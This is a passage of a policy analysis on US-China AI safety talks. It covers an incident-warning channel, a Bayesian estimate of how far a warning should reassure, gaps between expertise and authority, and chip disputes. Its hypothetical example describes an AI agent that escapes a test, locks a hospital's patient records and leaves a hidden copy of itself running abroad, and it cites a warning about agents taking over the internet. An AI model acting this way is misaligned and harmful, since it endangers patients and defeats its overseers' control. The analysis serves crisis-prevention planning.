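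Each country needs someone to answer when the other makes contact. Triolo wants dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing safety institutes or new regulators. Xiao would begin with emergency contacts at the relevant agencies and build a more formal system later. Under either plan, these people would need to be available at night and be allowed to send a first warning before ministers agree on its wording.

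The last requirement is to protect secrets. A warning might reveal a software flaw that the other side could exploit, or what an unreleased model can do. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on whether it protects such information. A short standard form could help without requiring a company to describe its model. It would give the time of the incident, the addresses of the computers involved, signs by which defenders can recognise the attack, and whether the sender has stopped it.

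The two militaries show how a communication channel can become routine. Under their maritime agreement, they meet to review how well both have followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they did so in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that in September they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because the victim of a cyberattack often can't tell who is responsible, whereas a captain can usually see whose ship is approaching.

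### One incident, step by step

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company, breaks into the network of a hospital group in Guangdong and locks the patient records. Chinese technicians trace the attack to rented servers in Virginia. To them, it could be an accident, a crime or the start of an American operation. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by AFP, finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

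With a working channel, the response might go like this:

1. Four hours later the company notices and stops the agent. The law gives it one hour to tell a US agency. Without that law, its lawyers might spend the weekend discussing what to admit.
2. The agency's specialists confirm that a foreign hospital has lost its records, which is well above either proposed threshold.
3. A duty officer sends Beijing the standard form and a telephone number.
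4. Chinese technicians check whether the addresses match and the attack stopped at the stated time. They report a second copy of the agent, still running on a server in Singapore.
5. The company helps to shut down the copy. The Americans must then decide whether to reveal the flaw that the agent used. The hospital needs to know it, but American hospitals may have the same flaw and need time to repair it.

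How far the warning should reassure Beijing depends on when it would expect to receive one. Say that Chinese officials initially put the chance of a deliberate attack at 40%. They believe the Americans would send a warning after 80% of accidents, and would send a false one after 20% of deliberate attacks to disguise them. If a warning arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate is:

(0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.08 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 14%

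The table repeats the calculation for a channel with slow reporting and for one that attackers routinely abuse. All the numbers are invented.

| Accidents followed by a warning | Attacks followed by a false warning | Chance of a deliberate attack if a warning arrives | Chance if none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 73% |
| 30% | 20% | 31% | 43% |
| 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |

With good reporting, a warning is very reassuring, but the absence of one is alarming. If the company failed to notice what its agent was doing, Beijing would receive no warning and would be more suspicious than if the channel did not exist. The governments therefore need reliable reporting at home before they depend on the channel. In the second row, where reporting is slow, a warning is much less useful.

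The last row shows why a warning needs evidence that an attacker would not want to provide. A deliberate attacker could easily send a form, but would defeat the purpose of the attack by stopping it and helping the hospital recover.

### Who has the expertise and who has the authority

An American duty officer can send such a warning only if an agency has been given that job. Asia Society argues that neither government has a single institution that can test advanced models, understand the security risks, deal with foreign officials and get a decision from top leaders. It calls this the expertise-authority gap, because the people who know how to test models are mostly not the ones with the power to make decisions.

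| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with the companies' consent | Several research institutes, linked in a network that does no testing of its own |
| Security and intelligence | The National Security Agency and others | The ministries of state security and public security |
| Rules for companies | No agency controls the release of models | The Cyberspace Administration, which registers AI services |
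| Talks with foreign governments | The Treasury and the State Department | The foreign and commerce ministries |
| Direct access to the leader | Bessent | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |

The American centre has the government's largest group of frontier-model testers, but it is politically weak. In April the White House pushed out the centre's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations. An executive order that month created a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and asked companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to models before release. Participation is voluntary. Bessent has Trump's support, but Asia Society points out that his staff is small and the Treasury has little experience of AI policy.

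China's foreign ministry can negotiate but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that control AI. The country's AI testers work at institutes in the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network formed in 2025. One of these institutes, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make its presence at the talks awkward. The American testers therefore have no obvious Chinese counterpart.

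Xiao describes a similar gap, but between the companies and universities that have most of the knowledge and the governments that have the authority. If she is right, giving agencies more power would not be enough, because the people who understand the newest models would still work elsewhere.

Concern about cyberattacks did the most to bring the two governments together, but cyberattacks are also among the hardest subjects to discuss, because each side's experts know about operations against the other. Asia Society thinks nuclear and radiological risks may be easier to start with. The US Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for these risks since April 2024, and China's official safety framework lists the same kind of misuse.

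The argument helps explain why the Geneva talks did not last. According to Asia Society, generalist diplomats and White House officials ran them, and they did not continue after the president changed. Ryan Hass, a former US official, gives a different reason in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He calls the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides had not agreed on an agenda beforehand. Officials could agree on an agenda without creating a new agency.

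Bureaucracy may not be the main obstacle now. Washington acted quickly when it issued the June order against Fable 5, and it could probably assemble a team of testers, diplomats and security officials within weeks if it treated the dialogue as equally urgent. The gap may persist partly because the talks are not a priority. Asia Society itself accepts that distrust and competition are fundamental.

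### Competition during the talks

The United States and China had several disputes over AI between the summits. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the American frontier, officials in Washington debated whether Chinese developers had copied the abilities of American models by training on their answers. Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies. A Chinese government database listed an alleged back door in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba stopped its staff from using Claude. Xiao warned that such disputes could undermine the dialogue before it began.

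Chips remained the main dispute. In November the H200 was still the best American AI chip that China could buy with a licence. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to develop its own. If so, Washington has less to bargain with than it expected, because an offer of more H200 licences would matter little to a government that prefers its companies to buy Chinese chips.

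Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xiao had advised against imposing new restrictions just before a dialogue.

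The Shenzhen meeting went ahead anyway. This gives some support to MacCarthy and Schonander, who want the two governments to keep export controls out of the safety talks. But Xi risked little by attending a meeting in his own country. A better test would be whether China accepts a limit or shares sensitive information while the controls are getting stricter.

Both governments also continued to talk about winning. In May Trump said of the AI race, "we are going to win it", and a year earlier Xi had called on China to "win superiority" in AI. When Bessent announced the military understanding in an interview, he also said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict between the understanding and keeping the lead. There is none if the understanding covers only who gives military orders, but a limit on the models themselves would affect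 the lead.

Each side could tell its public that it was negotiating from strength. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier to approve the talks. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators instead said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, told a panel that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

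### What the talks could achieve

Specialists disagree about whether the governments should bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to share what they know about hacking, weapons and unreliable models, without either side making its own precautions depend on the other's. They cite the Lima statement as an example because each country already had its own reasons to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. McGuire, whose proposal they reject, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

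The exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander propose would be a good way to spread precautions that each country would take on its own. It could not slow a race, because neither side would learn whether the other was holding back. McGuire's constraints might slow one if the two sides could verify them. But after the September summit, even McGuire thought its modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

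Chinese specialists also have limited expectations, although they want more reciprocity. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that China would not accept assessment rules written only by the United States. Xiao would start with misuse by criminals and terrorists, where interests overlap most, and suggests voluntary lists of unacceptable AI cyberattacks and of infrastructure that both sides agree to protect. Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposes extending the commitment on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, but considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

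Asia Society expects the process to take at least one or two years and to lead to contacts between testers and a few narrow confidence-building measures, not a treaty. Chan also considers an arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Amodei warned in September that agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, which is less time than Asia Society expects the process to take. If his estimate is right, the incident channel matters more than the rest of the agenda, because it could be useful before the governments agree on anything else.

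| Result | Evidence for it | Level of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments' texts | 1 |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent's account | 2, if China confirms it |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's stated expectation | 3, if it takes place |
| Incident channel | Both governments' texts | 4, in intention |

The channel is the governments' strongest commitment, but they have only agreed to set it up, so the talks remain at level 1. To reach level 4 in practice, each government would have to promise to warn the other and have people ready to do so.

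Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. They could use the meeting to define what counts as an incident, name the staff for the channel or put the military understanding in writing. The wider summit is unlikely to add much on AI, since the United States has asked the G20 not to govern it. Trade may take up much of the leaders' time, because their extended truce was due to expire in January.
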